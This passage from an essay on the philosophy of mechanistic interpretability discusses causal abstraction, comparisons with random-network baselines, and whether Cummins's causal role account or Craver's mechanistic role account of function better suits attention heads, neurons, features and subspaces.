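The proof shows only that such a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some. They used the indirect object task with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names in the sentence came in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Complicated translations reached 100 percent accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. These translations also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the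 task.

One attempt failed, in a version of the task with two pairs. The proposed algorithm copies the first input and does everything else in one step. Its score stayed near 50 percent with every kind of translation, probably because the trained translation was not powerful enough.

The same experiments suggest a remedy, which is to test whether a simple translation works on the trained model but fails on the same model with random weights. If it does, training has probably put the variable there. Linear translations, which only rotate the activity, came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and progressively simpler translations worked as training went on.

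*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers with those trained on real ones. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs a model's activity and by how well automated descriptions of its features score. In many settings, the two groups scored about equally well on these measures. The random transformer, like the reversed human gene in yeast, is a baseline for how much apparent function to expect where there is none.

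A description of a feature in the random network may still be true. For example, a feature may be active mainly on French text, presumably because French text differs from other text before the network processes it. But the feature has no causal role function in predicting French words, because the random network can't predict them. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks, along with measures of how abstract a feature is.

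### Limiting the matchings, and stating the interventions

In response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can use even a contrived translation to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, and that such control is one mark of a good causal explanation. They doubt that we could ask for much more when explaining one precisely defined behaviour.

Their own example shows why many people would. In it, a circuit for the task with two pairs has a part D₁ that records whether the first pair matches and a part D₂ that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. We can still recover whether the second pair matches by comparing D₁ with D₂, so a suitable translation matches this circuit to the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. But to set B₁ to "same" in this translation, we have to rebuild D₂ so that it ignores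 the first pair.

By Craver's standard, the circuit doesn't contain the mechanism that the algorithm describes. If an experimenter changes D₁ directly, the answer stays the same, so D₁ is not on the causal path from the input to the output. Cummins could reach the same conclusion, because D₁'s capacity to compare the first pair doesn't help explain how this circuit answers. The translation hides this by counting a change to D₂ as a change to B₁.

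Geiger and colleagues accept that we usually want to know how a system will behave in new cases, as well as to control it. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations should also manage with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. This prediction works only if the algorithm's variables correspond to something the system itself can use for new inputs. Geiger and colleagues therefore favour restricting the translations to ones that suit the system, such as linear ones for neural networks. They cite evidence that variables found with linear translations help predict what language models do on altered versions of a task, for instance when a price appears in a different currency.

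With this restriction, researchers could miss information that a network stores in a way no linear translation can find. Small recurrent networks have learned to store information this way when repeating sequences. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable found in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who search only with linear methods are unlikely to find one. So failure to match an algorithm to a network shows that the algorithm is absent only if the network would have stored its variables in a form that a linear translation can find.

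Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a different rule, under which every claim about a network's internals must specify the quantity it is about, the interventions that would measure it, and the rival explanations that those interventions can't rule out. They compare these explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

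Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activity, that is evidence that the layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence that the change has this effect on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. Similarly, finding a circuit by ablation supports a claim about what that ablation does, but not the claim that the behaviour depends on this circuit alone.

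This would make many function claims longer but easier to check. For the circuit in GPT-2 small, a researcher would have to state which ablation produced the score and that other circuits might score equally well. The proposal gives no way to choose interventions, but it would reveal when a translation requires rebuilding D₂ to change B₁.

### Philosophers on the search for mechanisms

Several philosophers take the name "mechanistic interpretability" seriously and compare the field with the life sciences. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024) urge AI researchers to use biologists' strategies for discovering mechanisms, because studying a trained network piecemeal does not show how it works as a whole. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) define the field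 partly by its aim of giving causal-mechanistic explanations that could turn out to be false. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Iwan Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that the field's basic concepts need philosophical work.

None of these proposals depends on a choice between causal role and mechanistic role functions. Geiger and colleagues cite Cummins's 1975 paper for the idea that an internal state gets its meaning partly from its causal role, but they don't compare his account with Craver's. Joshi and colleagues trace the word "mechanistic" back to Machamer, Darden and Craver, and mainly take from that tradition the demand for causal explanations.

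The comparison with biology is fair for research such as the work on the GPT-2 small circuit, in which researchers started from the network's parts. It is less apt for causal abstraction, in which researchers start from an algorithm and require only that something in the network correspond to each step. According to the mechanism sketch argument, such an algorithm would be an unfinished description of a mechanism. D₁ and D₂ show that adding a location for each variable doesn't always complete the description, because the location may be an artefact of the translation.

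### Which account fits which unit

The two accounts suit different units, mainly because researchers know in advance where some units are in the network's wiring, but not others.

| Unit | Causal role function | Mechanistic role function |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Works well if the head has a clear capacity, such as copying | Works well, because researchers know the head's place and can trace its connections |
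| Single neuron | Often hard to state, because many neurons respond to unrelated things | The place is clear, but the contribution may make sense only as part of a group |
| Whole layer | Of little interest, because the layer does so many things at once | The place is clear, but the unit is too large to show how the work is organised |
| Learned feature | Works if changing the feature changes the behaviour as predicted | Needs the parts that write the feature and the parts that read it |
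| Subspace matched to an algorithm's variable | Works naturally, because the algorithm is the analysis | Works only if the translation is simple and later parts respond to the variable |

For attention heads, Craver's account is the better guide, because it requires information that researchers can get and that distinguishes heads with similar capacities. For features and subspaces, it is usually safer to claim only a causal role, and only after an intervention and a comparison with a random network. Researchers could justify claiming a mechanistic role for the J-space if they identified the heads and neurons that put a concept into it, then showed that separate processes, such as answering a question and planning a later step, fail when those heads and neurons can no longer do so.
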